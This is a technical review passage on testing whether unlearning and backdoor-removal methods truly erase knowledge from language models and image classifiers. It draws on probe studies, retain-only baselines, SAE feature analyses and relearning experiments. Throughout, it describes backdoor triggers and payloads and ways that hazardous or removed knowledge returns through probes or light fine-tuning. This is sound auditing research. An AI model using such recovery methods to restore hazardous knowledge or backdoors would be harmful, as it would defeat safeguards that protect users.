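Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, used probes on "Who's Harry Potter", a version of Llama-2 7B that Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich had fine-tuned on text with the books' names and terms replaced by generic words. GPT-4 graded how much the model's continuations drew on the series, and by that measure its familiarity with Harry Potter had fallen by 77%.

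Lynch and colleagues used 1,239 trivia questions with two possible answers each, in an easy version and a hard version whose wrong answers were more plausible. They trained linear probes at every layer on the hidden state of the last token. They trained some probes with the right answers as labels and others without labels, to find a direction that classifies opposite answers oppositely. On the easy questions, the labelled probes were as accurate on the unlearned model as on the original, and more accurate than the original model's own answers. On the hard questions, the probes on the unlearned model did slightly worse. The unlabelled probes performed erratically from layer to layer.

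The original model was the only reference, since there is no copy of Llama-2 trained without Harry Potter. A model that had never been trained on the books might also do well on the easy questions, because their wrong answers are less plausible. The hard questions are a better test, and the unlearned model scored slightly lower on them. The probes also had little suppressed knowledge to recover, because the unlearned model answered the two-choice questions almost as well as the original and did better on short-answer questions. Unlearning had mainly stopped it from using the books' vocabulary, which is what the familiarity grade detects.

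### How much the output can hide

Two years later, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, gave the idea of suppression a mathematical form. They consider the last hidden state, $R$, and the output matrix, $W$. Let $S$ stand for the sensitive content, such as the right answer to a forget-set question, which varies from question to question. For any direction $v$ of length 1 in the space of hidden states, the state splits into

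$$R = r_0 + (\mu_S + \zeta)\,v + \xi$$

where $r_0$ is the average state, $\mu_S$ is how far along $v$ the states for answer $S$ lie on average, $\zeta$ is the remaining variation along $v$, and $\xi$ is everything at right angles to $v$. The theorem assumes that $\zeta$ and $\xi$ are independent of both the prompt and $S$, and that $\zeta$ follows a normal distribution with variance $\tau^2$. So $\mu_S$ is a signal and $\zeta$ is noise on top of it.

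Whether the signal reaches the output depends on what $W$ does to $v$. The softmax ignores a constant added to every word's score, so a movement along $v$ has no effect on the output if $Wv$ has the same value for every word. The number $\varepsilon$ measures how far $Wv$ is from that case:

$$\varepsilon = \min_{\lambda}\,\max_i\,\big|(Wv)_i - \lambda\big|$$

The mutual information $I(A;B)$ is the average amount by which learning $B$ reduces uncertainty about $A$. Here it is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. With $Z$ for the next token and $C$ for the text before it, the theorem states that

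$$I(S;R) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(1 + \frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right), \qquad I(S;Z \mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\text{Var}(\mu_S)$$

$N(\mu_S)$ is the entropy power, a measure of how spread out the signal is. For a normal distribution it equals the variance.

To get the bound on the hidden state, Reisizadeh and colleagues keep only its position along $v$, which is signal plus noise. Discarding the rest of the state cannot add information, so a lower bound for the position also holds for the full state. The entropy power of a sum of independent quantities is at least the sum of their entropy powers, so the position has an entropy power of at least $N(\mu_S) + \tau^2$. The noise alone has entropy power $\tau^2$, and the bound is half the logarithm of the ratio of $N(\mu_S) + \tau^2$ to $\tau^2$.

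For the output, they compare two answers $s$ and $s'$. Switching from one to the other changes each word's score by at most $\varepsilon|\mu_s - \mu_{s'}|$, apart from a shared constant. The divergence between the two resulting word distributions is at most half the square of that bound, which averages to $\varepsilon^2\,\text{Var}(\mu_S)$ over random pairs of answers.

Suppose the signal is normal with variance 1, so that $N(\mu_S) = \text{Var}(\mu_S) = 1$, and take $\tau^2 = 0.25$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The hidden state then contains at least ½ log(1 + 4) = 0.80 nats of information about the answer, a little more than is needed to decide between two equally likely answers. The output contains at most 0.01² × 1 = 0.0001 nats. Reducing $\varepsilon$ further would lower the bound for the output without changing the bound for the hidden state.

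The theorem proves that suppression is possible, but not that training produces it. It assumes a direction with these properties, and neither the gradient difference loss nor the NPO loss specifically selects one. Unlearning usually changes weights throughout the network, so it could also shrink the signal $\mu_S$, which would lower the bound on the hidden state.

The two bounds also don't quite match, because the first averages over all prompts while the second holds the prompt fixed. In an ordinary language model the prompt determines the hidden state completely, so once the prompt is fixed, the output provides no further information about $S$, in either the original model or the unlearned one. This determinism also contradicts the assumption that the noise is independent of the prompt. Both problems can be fixed by treating the variation between prompts as the noise, assuming only that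 it is independent of $S$, and dropping $C$ from the second bound. The same steps then give $I(S;Z) \le \varepsilon^2\,\text{Var}(\mu_S)$. The bound on the hidden state is uninformative if the possible answers form a finite list, such as two hundred birthplaces, because the entropy power is then zero and the bound guarantees only that the information is not negative.

### Generative probes on three benchmarks

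To see what information real unlearned models contain, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a generative probe at each layer. They initialized each probe with the model's output matrix, trained it on 80% of the forget-set questions, and tested it on the other 20%.

| Benchmark | Model | What the probe had to produce |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Llama-3.2, 1 billion parameters | Answers about 20 invented authors (400 questions) |
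| MUSE-News | Llama-2, 7 billion | The rest of 100 news articles, and answers to 100 questions about the news |
| WMDP, biology | Zephyr, 7 billion | Free-form answers to the hazardous-knowledge questions |

On TOFU, probes on the hidden layers of almost every unlearned model recovered more of the forgotten answers than the model's output contained. On MUSE, the unlearned models reproduced almost none of the articles word for word, but probes on several layers recovered a significant part of the text. Probes on the last few layers also answered the news questions better than the models did.

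The biology results are the most relevant to choosing a probe. After unlearning, the RMU model had lower multiple-choice accuracy (31.2%) than the SimNPO (41.6%) and NPO (42.5%) models, and linear probes in *The WMDP Benchmark* had recovered little from RMU models. Yet the generative probes extracted more hazardous content from the RMU model than from the other two. Reisizadeh and colleagues explain that a method can defeat a multiple-choice test by scrambling the ranking of a few answer letters at one position. A generative probe can use the hidden state at every word of the answer.

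One example question is what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, which the article gives as 2005. Models unlearned with NPO, SimNPO and a more robust variant of NPO called SAM output 2004, 2000 and 2001, but the probe at layer 28 predicted 2005 for all three.

In that example, a probe might find enough to suggest the year even in a model not trained on the article. John and Furnish entered a civil partnership in December 2005, a widely reported event that could have appeared in Llama-2's pre-training data. Reisizadeh and colleagues compare the unlearned models with the original model, which was trained on everything. They report no probe of a retain-only model, although TOFU supplies one.

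This gap is serious because the probe is so large. An output matrix for Llama-2 7B has about 131 million entries, and on the news questions the probe trained on about 80 examples. TOFU has twenty questions per author, so splitting the data by question rather than by author would let a probe train on some questions about an author and be tested on others about the same author. As a partial safeguard, the same probe on a model unlearned with Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method answered the stag-party question with "2 Silicon Valley techies". Its training examples alone therefore did not supply the year, though that method also trains the model's states to defeat such probes.

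Unlearning also only partly suppressed the outputs in most tests. On TOFU, the original model scored only 26.7 on entailment, which checks whether a generated answer implies the right one, and the unlearned models scored between 15.6 and 22.4. On the news questions, NPO lowered the score from 63.7 to 41.3. Only in the word-for-word test on MUSE was the output score near zero while a layer still held the text.

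### Unlearning against the probe

The remedy in the same work is Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression (PARS). It adds a term to the NPO loss:

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}} - \frac{\beta}{k}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} L_{\text{probe}}^{(\ell)}(\theta, \phi^*)$$

Here $\phi^*$ is the best set of generative probes for the current model, and $k$ is the number of layers they read, four in these experiments. The minus sign means that the model is trained to make the best probes fail. Song and colleagues had penalised what a fixed lens could read, and a model can evade that penalty by moving a fact into directions the lens does not read. A probe that retrains as the model changes can still find the fact, as long as it stays readable at one of the chosen layers.

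| TOFU, percent unless noted | Original | NPO | RMU | PARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten answers in the output | 26.7 | 18.6 | 17.4 | 13.0 |
| Leakage over 64 sampled answers | 84.3 | 75.9 | 96.7 | 73.7 |
| Answers about retained authors | 30.9 | 29.6 | 35.4 | 34.7 |
| Membership score (no unit) | −1.8 | −3.6 | −3.1 | −104.6 |

PARS performs best, but by less than the paper's introduction claims. Reisizadeh and colleagues credit it there with perfect forgetting on TOFU and an 82.7% reduction in leakage over sampled answers. Their results table shows 13.0 for forgetting on TOFU and a drop in leakage from 84.3 to 73.7, about 13%. After light retraining, PARS was level with NPO on TOFU and clearly ahead of it on the news articles.

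The membership score uses word probabilities to estimate whether a text was in the training data. Lower scores count as better, but the aim is to resemble a retain-only model, and there is no reason to expect such a model to score −104.6 when the others score between −1.8 and −6.3. An outsider could use a value that extreme to identify which texts someone wanted removed. PARS also needs about two more hours of training than NPO and up to 50% more graphics memory.

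### An audit with a retain-only baseline

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, did include the missing reference. Their probes have a narrower task, which is to decide from a hidden state whether the input belonged to the forget set. Let $Y$ be that yes-or-no label, $B$ the hidden state of the original model and $U$ the hidden state of the unlearned one. What the original reveals about membership splits into two parts:

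$$I(Y;B) = I_{\text{unique}} + I_{\text{shared}}$$

Goel and colleagues count the unique part, the information about $Y$ found only in the original model, as knowledge that unlearning removed. They call the shared part, found in both models, residual knowledge. To estimate residual knowledge, they train one logistic regression on each model's final-layer states and require the two to make the same predictions. The better the regressions predict $Y$ under this constraint, the more information the models share, up to one bit because $Y$ has two values.

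These are their figures for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU, with the sum of the two parts added:

| Method | Shared (bits) | Unique to the original (bits) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| Gradient difference | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.08 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Retain-only model | 0.002 | not given | |

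Across three families of models, unlearning left between 0.07 and 0.45 bits of residual knowledge, compared with 0.002 to 0.003 bits after retraining on the retain set. Models with more residual knowledge were also easier to attack, both by fine-tuning and by removing an internal refusal signal. Residual knowledge was more strongly associated with vulnerability to these attacks than the results of a standard membership test were.

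The last column is a reason not to read the ranking too closely. The sum describes only the original model, so it should be the same in every row, but it rises from 0.63 to 0.89, a spread larger than the gap between NPO and RMU. The near-zero score of the retain-only model is also odd. That model was trained on the retained authors and not on the others, so one would expect its states to differ between the two groups, and the questions also contain the authors' names. Perhaps the way Goel and colleagues built the test set explains the score.

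They also turned the probes into a safeguard for a deployed model. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of membership that the two probes give, the risk score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p_1 + p_2)\,(1 - |p_1 - p_2|)$$

The score is high only when both probes are confident and agree. In one example, the probabilities are 0.92 and 0.85, which gives a score of 0.82, and the system declines to answer. This method raised the RMU model's forget quality from 0.72 to 0.83 and slightly reduced its usefulness. Computing the score requires the original model's hidden state for every query, so a company that used it would have to keep running the model it had promised to replace.

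### Restoring features in image classifiers

In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) edited hidden states as well as reading them. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few active features from a large learned set. Each feature has a direction and a strength, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as birds. Their models were image classifiers, specifically vision transformers pre-trained on the large ImageNet-21K collection and fine-tuned on ten classes.

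For the class to be forgotten, they picked the 20 or 40 features that identified it best. Switching those features off cut accuracy on that class by more than 80 points and barely affected the others, so the features were specific to it. They then set each feature $j$ in the unlearned model to

$$\hat{h}_j = h_{\text{unlearned},j} + 10\,(h_{\text{original},j} - h_{\text{unlearned},j})$$

and let the remaining layers finish the classification. If the model recognised the class again, they counted the class as suppressed and not deleted.

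Most of the twelve methods failed this test. The edit took a model trained on random labels for birds from 0% to 100% on birds. It also took the control, a pre-trained classifier fine-tuned only on the other nine classes, from 0% to between 95.7% and 99.6%, depending on the layer. Jang and colleagues attribute the control's result to pre-training, which had already taught the model what birds look like. The control therefore doesn't show how a model with no knowledge of birds would behave, and in this respect it resembles a never-poisoned model that can still write French.

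A more basic problem is that the formula copies the original model's features into the unlearned one. The test therefore partly recovers information that it added itself, and success mainly shows that the later layers can still turn bird features into the label "bird". The test can also miss knowledge that remains. If the unlearned model's features are unchanged, the difference in the formula is zero and the edit does nothing, so a method that altered only the last layers would wrongly count as deletion. EU-K, the only method that stayed at 0% everywhere, resets some layers and retrains them. If those layers sit above the ones Jang and colleagues edited, its perfect score would be an artefact.

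### A trigger is in the prompt, a fact is not

Finding a backdoor's trigger phrase with a probe doesn't show that the backdoor remains. Any model's hidden states carry the words "seven copper lanterns" when they are in the prompt, so a probe for the phrase should succeed even on a model that was never poisoned. Probes for a fact avoid this problem when the answer isn't in the prompt. The question about Mara Velden doesn't mention "Tartu", so if a probe can reliably find it, the information must have come from either the model's weights or the probe's own training.

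| What the probe looks for | Where the information can come from | Expected in a model without the training |
|---|---|---|
| Velden's birthplace, from a question about her | Weights | Little beyond guessing |
| Whether a question is about a forgotten author | The name in the prompt, and weights | Possibly a lot |
| Whether the prompt contains the lantern phrase | The prompt | Nearly everything |
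| Whether the answer to an English prompt with the phrase will be in French | Weights | Nothing |

Decoding the trigger from a cleaned model shows little unless a never-poisoned model scores lower, which it might in some places. Suppose a probe trained on the state just before the answer begins detects the phrase 95% of the time in the cleaned model and 60% of the time in the never-poisoned one. Poisoning would then have trained the model to carry the phrase forward, and cleaning would have left a trace of that training, though only in how the model recognizes the trigger.

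The membership probes of Goel and colleagues resemble a trigger probe more than a probe for Velden's birthplace, because the prompt already contains the name that reveals the answer. The backdoor's counterpart of a forgotten fact is the link from trigger to payload. To look for that link, a probe has to predict the payload from a prompt in which only the trigger indicates it.

### A live backdoor that language probes miss

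Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, ran something close to that test on Gaperon-8B, an English-French model with 8 billion parameters. Its developers had planted a harmless backdoor during pre-training. Three Latin words (nine tokens) make the model continue an English text in French about 99% of the time. The backdoor was active throughout the study, and nobody had tried to remove it.

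To find where the signal travels, Kulumba and colleagues ran the model on prompts with the trigger, and again with the trigger's tokens replaced by noise. They then copied hidden states from the noisy run into the intact one, one layer at a time. Copying the state at the last token of the prompt eliminated the preference for French at every layer. When ordinary English words replaced the trigger instead of noise, the same procedure removed about 95% of the preference. So the state at that position carries the trigger's effect through every layer. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 assemble the signal there from the trigger's tokens. The feed-forward network in the last layer then turns it into French, accounting for about 63% of the total effect.

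Kulumba and colleagues also trained a linear probe at each layer on 30 pairs of French and English sentences. The probe labelled ordinary French as French at every layer. It mostly labelled prompts with the trigger as English through the middle and late layers, most clearly from layer 17 to layer 26, and labelled them as French again only at the very end. They conclude that the signal takes a detour at right angles to the direction that separates the two languages.

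The paper's own check weakens its geometric explanation, because the direction from English to French was stable only in the first six layers, and between layers 16 and 29 there was no well-defined axis for the signal to be at right angles to. There is also a simpler explanation. The probe learned to identify the language of a text, not the language the model is about to use. A triggered prompt is an English text with three Latin words at the end, so "English" correctly describes what the model has read.

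Whatever the explanation, the result matters to a defender. A probe for the payload's language found nothing for ten layers in a fully working backdoor, so the same reading on a cleaned model would not show that the link is gone. The theorem describes a state that holds information the output does not show, whereas here the probe cannot find in the state something that the output does show.

A probe that detects the trigger is no more useful, since it would succeed on any model. A useful probe must detect something other than the trigger's words or the patterns that normally accompany the payload.

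### Features that need both the trigger and the poisoned weights

Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, have a way to isolate that something. They run a clean model and a backdoored model on each input, once with the trigger and once without, and record how strongly the model prefers the attacker's label to the right one. Call this preference $g$, with subscripts for the model (clean or poisoned) and the input (plain or triggered). The part of the shift that neither the trigger nor the poisoned weights produce alone is

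$$\text{interaction} = (g_{\text{poisoned, triggered}} - g_{\text{poisoned, plain}}) - (g_{\text{clean, triggered}} - g_{\text{clean, plain}})$$

The second bracket subtracts whatever the trigger's words do to a model without the backdoor, which is the correction that a trigger probe lacks. On Gemma-2 9B, which Zeng and colleagues had backdoored to misclassify news stories, the result was lopsided:

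| Trigger | Total shift | Trigger alone | Poisoned weights alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | about +27 | +0.7 | +2.9 | +23.5 |
| Phrase | +18.7 | +0.5 | +0.0 | +18.2 |
| Writing style | +15.4 | +0.3 | +1.4 | +13.7 |

A sparse autoencoder with 131,000 features then locates the interaction in specific features. One feature had an average strength of 0.4 when the clean model read the trigger, 0.4 when the backdoored model read plain text, and 14.1 when the backdoored model read the trigger. It therefore responds to more than the trigger's words, which the clean model also read. Another feature dropped to zero when the backdoor fired but was active at 13 to 16 in the other three conditions, as if the backdoor had switched off the normal classification.

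How much of a backdoor shows up this way depends on how the attacker built it. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to examples and changes their labels to the target. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already have the target label. Of the 60 most influential features, 27 to 35 were of the interaction type in the dirty-label attacks, but only 10 to 16 were in the clean-label attacks. Most of the influential features in the clean-label attacks were also active on ordinary inputs or had changed for all inputs, so a probe for a clean-label backdoor would have to separate it from normal classification.

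All these backdoors were active when Zeng and colleagues measured them. Their defense resets the suspicious features to reference values while the model runs. This lowered the attack success rate to 10.8% or less in most dirty-label settings but did not change the poisoned weights.

The design could be extended to backdoor removal by adding the cleaned model as a third row, after the clean and backdoored models. If the feature that rose from 0.4 to 14.1 still reached 14 in a cleaned model that no longer gave the attacker's label, this would be the closest parallel to a fact that remains in a model after unlearning has changed its answer. A value of 0.4 would mean that this part of the link was gone, though other features might still carry the link.

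A feature can fire at full strength without affecting the model's output. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the 1-billion and 8-billion versions of Gaperon, again with the backdoors still active. They looked for features that fired on the trigger but not on ordinary translation requests or pre-training text. They then tested whether switching a feature off stopped the change of language, and whether switching it on caused the change without the trigger.

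How well a feature detected the trigger often did not match how well it controlled the output language. In layer 15 of the larger model, one type of autoencoder produced features that perfectly separated French triggers from the other texts. Switching such features on made the output French for only 2% of clean prompts, and switching them off lowered the French rate on triggered prompts by only 6 percentage points. Another type, trained on the same text, also produced perfect detectors, and some of its features made the output French for 89% of clean prompts. The feature that detected best and the one that controlled best could come from different training runs. Features in the attention and feed-forward outputs tended to detect the trigger without controlling the language, while the features that controlled it were mostly in the running hidden state.

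The controls were other prompts, not a never-poisoned model, so even a perfect detector might partly be responding to three unusual Latin words rather than the backdoor. A defender who found such a feature in a cleaned model would have to activate it and check whether the model produced French again.

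## Retraining the model lightly to see what returns

A probe can find a fact in a model's hidden states even when the model cannot output it. Light retraining also tests the output, because the tester then asks for the fact or inserts the trigger again. If the fact or payload returns faster than a reference model learns it from the same data, the removal method left some trace of the original training in the weights.

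### Excess recovery

Take a model $M$ that has gone through unlearning or backdoor removal, a reference model $M_{\text{ref}}$ that never had the training in question, and a short retraining procedure $F$. Let $s$ be the accuracy on the forgotten facts or, for a backdoor, the attack success rate (ASR). Then

$$\text{excess recovery} = s\big(F(M)\big) - s\big(F(M_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

Suppose a model has unlearned Mara Velden and 19 other authors and answers 8% of the questions about them correctly. After a short retraining, it answers 60% correctly. The same retraining takes the retain-only model from 6% to 15%. The excess recovery is the difference between 60% and 15%, or 45 points. The other 15 points are what any model would score from the training examples and guessing.

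Song and colleagues subtracted a retain-only model's revival rate in this way when they tested whether J-Access predicts recovery. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) builds the same comparison into its definition of tamper resistance. An unlearned model is tamper-resistant if, after relearning, it scores no higher on the forget set than a model trained from scratch without that set and then put through the same relearning.

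The result depends on how much retraining the tester does. The tested model and the reference model score about the same with no retraining, because both fail, and after a lot of retraining, because both learn the material. The gap appears in between, so the tester has to find an amount of retraining that teaches the reference model little. Counting the steps each model needs to reach a fixed score avoids choosing a single amount.

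A clear gap shows that something remained, but the absence of a gap is weaker evidence, because a different retraining procedure might have found one. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) states what full removal would require. For example, if the World Health Organization had begun in 1949 instead of 1948, the weights after unlearning should be the same, apart from randomness in training. In symbols, $I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$, where $Y$ is the answer (here the founding year), $\theta$ the original weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning.

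This standard also applies to backdoors. If the attacker had linked "seven copper lanterns" to German instead of French, the cleaned weights should not differ in any predictable way. No one can check this directly on a large model, so retraining serves as an approximate test.

### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

A model retrained on the forgotten facts themselves may just learn them again. Deeb and Roger avoid this by choosing facts that don't help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They retrain the unlearned model on four fifths of the facts (628) and test it on the remaining 157, so a correct answer has to come from the weights or from guessing.

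The experiments used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU, and training on wrong answers. Unlearning used plain sentences, while retraining and testing used four-option multiple-choice questions. The analysis included only runs in which the model lost at most 5% of its accuracy on retained material.

They measured the recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on the test facts after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. It was above 88% for every method on all three datasets of pre-training knowledge, which covered historical dates, general academic subjects and a filtered version of the hazardous-knowledge questions. Weakening the protection for retained material made little difference. On the dates, even a setting that cut accuracy on that material to 25% left most of the forgotten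 facts recoverable.

The recovery rate compares the unlearned model with one that still has the knowledge, whereas excess recovery compares it with one that never had it. A model that guesses among four options scores 25%, so its recovery rate is well above zero. This effect is small when the recovery rate is high. If the original model scored 80% and the unlearned one 71%, the recovery rate would be 89%, and subtracting the 25 points for guessing from both scores would lower it only to 84%.

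Low recovery rates look different when compared with retraining a model that never learned the facts. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on invented names with random birth years, then unlearned them. Retraining recovered less than 35% of these birthdays after unlearning with gradient difference or wrong answers, though the recovery rate for RMU was still high. The same retraining on a model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy. If the fine-tuned model answered nearly every question correctly (it reached 98% in a related experiment), a 35% recovery rate corresponds to about 34% accuracy. That is about three points above the model that never learned the birthdays, and the sampling error is up to 5.5 points. By this measure, gradient difference and wrong answers left almost no knowledge of the birthdays in the model.

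That result is informative only if the test can detect hidden birthdays. To check this, Deeb and Roger built a model that certainly still held them. They trained the birthdays into the lower half of the layers while freezing the upper half, then froze the lower half and unlearned using only the upper half. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, but retraining on other forgotten birthdays raised it to 83%. The test can therefore find fine-tuned facts when they are present, although facts deliberately hidden this way may be easier to recover than facts hidden naturally.

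They also retrained a model protected by RepNoise, a method designed to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. After a wide search over learning rates and training lengths, they recovered as much accuracy as they had gotten by fine-tuning the original model. With a narrower search, they might have concluded that the protection worked.

Deeb and Roger acknowledge that the test assumes unlearning hides many facts in the same way, so that retraining on some of them brings back the rest. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a separate part of the network, retraining on some would leave the others hidden, and the test would wrongly count them as removed.

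### Which text brings the facts back

The retraining data need not contain any forgotten facts. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Shengyuan Hu and colleagues (2025) made a model unlearn a passage from a Harry Potter novel, then fine-tuned it on general character descriptions written by a GPT model. The descriptions gave facts such as Harry's date of birth but did not contain the passage, yet the model reproduced it. This account includes no reference model, but a model is very unlikely to reproduce a passage from a novel by guessing.

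Shengyuan Hu and colleagues later proposed that recovery depends on how closely the retraining text matches the forgotten topic. Their benchmark, BLUR, sorts the text into three levels of relevance, and the most relevant text restored the most forgotten knowledge. Yoon and colleagues found two problems with that comparison. The three sets differed in size, so one pass through a larger set gave the model more updates. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so measuring it at one fixed point could miss the peak.

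When the experiments were repeated with the same number of steps for every set, and the highest score along the way was recorded, most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. In the Harry Potter case, "Lorem ipsum" filler text brought back about as much as text about Harry Potter did, as measured by the overlap between the model's answers and the original model's. Some of the gain from filler could come from repairing general damage, since a model that unlearning had left writing gibberish would score higher as soon as it formed normal sentences again. Overlap on questions unrelated to the forget set would be a better control for this than a retain-only model, which has no such damage.

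Yoon and colleagues then used TOFU to test another explanation, that sentence structure matters more than topic. They unlearned ten authors and focused on questions that ask for an author's full name, given a birthplace and date of birth. One retraining set contained questions about the same ten authors, but none that asked for their names. The other contained requests for full names in almost the same words, but about authors the model was supposed to remember. In the invented example, the first set would include a question about where Mara Velden was born, and the second would include one asking for the full name of another author born in Taipei.

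Under all three unlearning methods, retraining on structurally similar questions brought back more forgotten names than retraining on questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on the same-author questions recovered no names, while retraining on the structurally similar ones recovered names within a few updates.

The lack of a retain-only model in their main comparison is less serious than it looks. Such a model could not learn "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" (one of the forgotten names) from questions about other people, so any exact match in the second set must come from the weights. Only the first set could teach the answer, because it links his full name to his birthplace. Subtracting a reference model's score would probably have made the topical set look even weaker.

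Their explanation is that unlearning suppresses some words in an answer more than others. An answer such as "The author's full name is Mara Velden" consists of a template and a name. Many of the forgotten answers share the template, so their updates add up and make it very unlikely, while the name is suppressed less. Suppose unlearning lowers the probability of each template word to 0.001 but leaves each piece of the name at 0.3. The average losses are 6.9 and 1.2, so the template's loss is almost six times as large. The model almost never begins the sentence, so output tests don't reveal the name. A few updates on other authors' names make the template likely again, and the model then completes it with the forgotten name.

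As a remedy, Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase the forget-set questions in many forms before unlearning, so that no single template could absorb the updates. After 50 steps of unlearning with gradient ascent, the names no longer returned. The models also kept more of their general ability, and their average score on the retained authors was 0.31 instead of 0.16, although 0.31 is still low. They also found that retraining only a small set of added weights, a technique called LoRA, brought facts back faster and more fully than retraining the entire model. A test that uses only full fine-tuning may therefore understate what is left.

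### Recovery with no forgotten examples

It is hard to know what perfect unlearning would look like in a language model, because retraining one without the forgotten data usually takes too much computation. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore used small image classifiers. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, which fall into ten classes, and then made it forget 500 unusual pictures of airplanes. A model trained from scratch without those pictures recognised about half of them, since they are atypical but still airplanes. Successful unlearning should therefore also leave accuracy on them near 50%.

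Many of the methods Siddiqui and colleagues tried reached about 50% accuracy on the forgotten images. They then fine-tuned these models on the retained images alone. Accuracy on the forgotten images rose to nearly 100%, while the model trained from scratch stayed at 50%. The excess recovery was almost 50 points. Their main demonstration used 300 epochs (full passes through the data), as many as the original training, so the retraining was not light. But they report near-complete recovery for many methods after only ten epochs.

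One plausible explanation is that the original weights were already a good solution for the retained images. Unlearning moves the model only a short way from those weights, so training on the retained images leads it back to them and restores its memory of the forgotten images. A model trained from scratch has no such solution nearby.

The effect was specific to unusual pictures, so unlearning failed on the ones it should have affected most. On typical pictures, the unlearned models behaved much like the model trained from scratch, because any model that has learned about airplanes recognises an ordinary airplane.

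### Bringing a backdoor back

For a backdoor, a tester can't retrain on some facts and test on others, because there is only one link from trigger to payload. The retraining data must contain that link, and the test shows whether it works on new inputs. The model will therefore learn some of the link during retraining, so the tester needs a never-poisoned model for comparison.

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, poisoned image classifiers with four kinds of trigger, including a small checkerboard patch in the corner of a picture and faint noise blended over the whole picture. They then cleaned the models with five published defences and retuned each cleaned model for five epochs. On CIFAR-10, the retuning set had 1,000 images, of which one to ten had the trigger and the attacker's label.

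They kept these numbers small because, with ten checkerboard images instead of five, the never-poisoned reference model also began to learn the backdoor, which would have hidden the difference. The table shows averages over the four attacks, calculated from their results for a ResNet-18 at a 5% poisoning rate.

| Model | ASR before retuning | ASR after retuning | Excess recovery (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
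| Never-poisoned | 0.7% | 2.7% | 0 |
| Cleaned with the real trigger | 1.3% | 2.2% | −0.5 |
| ANP (prunes neurons) | 1.5% | 83.9% | 81.2 |
| FT-SAM (fine-tuning) | 3.0% | 87.3% | 84.5 |
| BTI (reconstructs the trigger) | 1.5% | 92.1% | 89.4 |
| FST (fine-tuning) | 0.7% | 93.9% | 91.2 |
| I-BAU (fine-tuning) | 2.9% | 98.3% | 95.6 |

Before retuning, the FST models and the never-poisoned model had the same ASR of 0.7%, so the usual test did not distinguish them. After retuning on a few poisoned images, their ASRs differed by 91 points. Min and colleagues report average recoveries of about 82% for ANP and 85% for FST across all their settings.

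The paper describes the recovery as consistent across datasets and networks, but its detailed results include exceptions. On the larger ResNet-50, models cleaned with I-BAU reached an ASR of only 17.9% for the checkerboard trigger and 23.7% for an attack that leaves the labels correct. Models cleaned with FT-SAM reached 18.0% for the second attack. These values are above the never-poisoned model's 4% or so, but far from a full return of the backdoor. The most effective defence may therefore depend on the attack and the network.

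In the row for the real trigger, the defender knows the trigger, adds it to clean images and trains the model to label them correctly. Li and colleagues' overwrite fine-tuning does the same for language models. Min and colleagues take this row as evidence that lasting removal is possible. The result may reflect slightly more than removal of the old link, because the model has also learned that the trigger is irrelevant, which a never-poisoned model has not. That training might make a new link harder to form.

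### How fast a backdoor goes back in

Two years earlier, in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, Sha, He and colleagues (2022) had measured how quickly a removed backdoor returns instead of the final ASR. They proposed a defence called super-fine-tuning, which repeatedly raises the learning rate to a high value and lowers it again. High rates make the model forget the trigger, and low rates preserve its normal accuracy. They then let an attacker repeat the original attack on the cleaned models.

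On CIFAR-10 with the patch trigger and 1% of the data poisoned, a clean model took 15 epochs to reach an attack success rate (ASR) of 82%, while models that had gone through a defence passed that level after three to six epochs. With 10% of the data poisoned, a clean model took seven epochs to reach an ASR similar to what a super-fine-tuned model reached in two.

With 0.1% of the data poisoned, three epochs of retraining gave super-fine-tuned models an attack success rate of only 2.3%, compared with 76.3% for models cleaned with a defence called ABL. So the defences differ in what they leave behind, as the unlearning methods in the J-Access audit did.

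Neither backdoor study establishes why the cleaned models learn faster. Sha and colleagues put back only the same backdoor, so the cleaned model might have kept part of it or might have become easier to backdoor in general. Planting a different trigger in the same model would separate the two explanations. If the model also learned the new backdoor within a few epochs, fast relearning of the old one would be weak evidence that any of it had remained. Min and colleagues' comparison has a related weakness, because their never-poisoned reference model did not go through the five defences. Running each defence on a never-poisoned model before retuning would show how much of the recovery comes from the defence itself. The defences are unlikely to account for all of an 80- or 90-point effect, especially since models cleaned with the real trigger also went through extra fine-tuning and resisted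 recovery of the backdoor.

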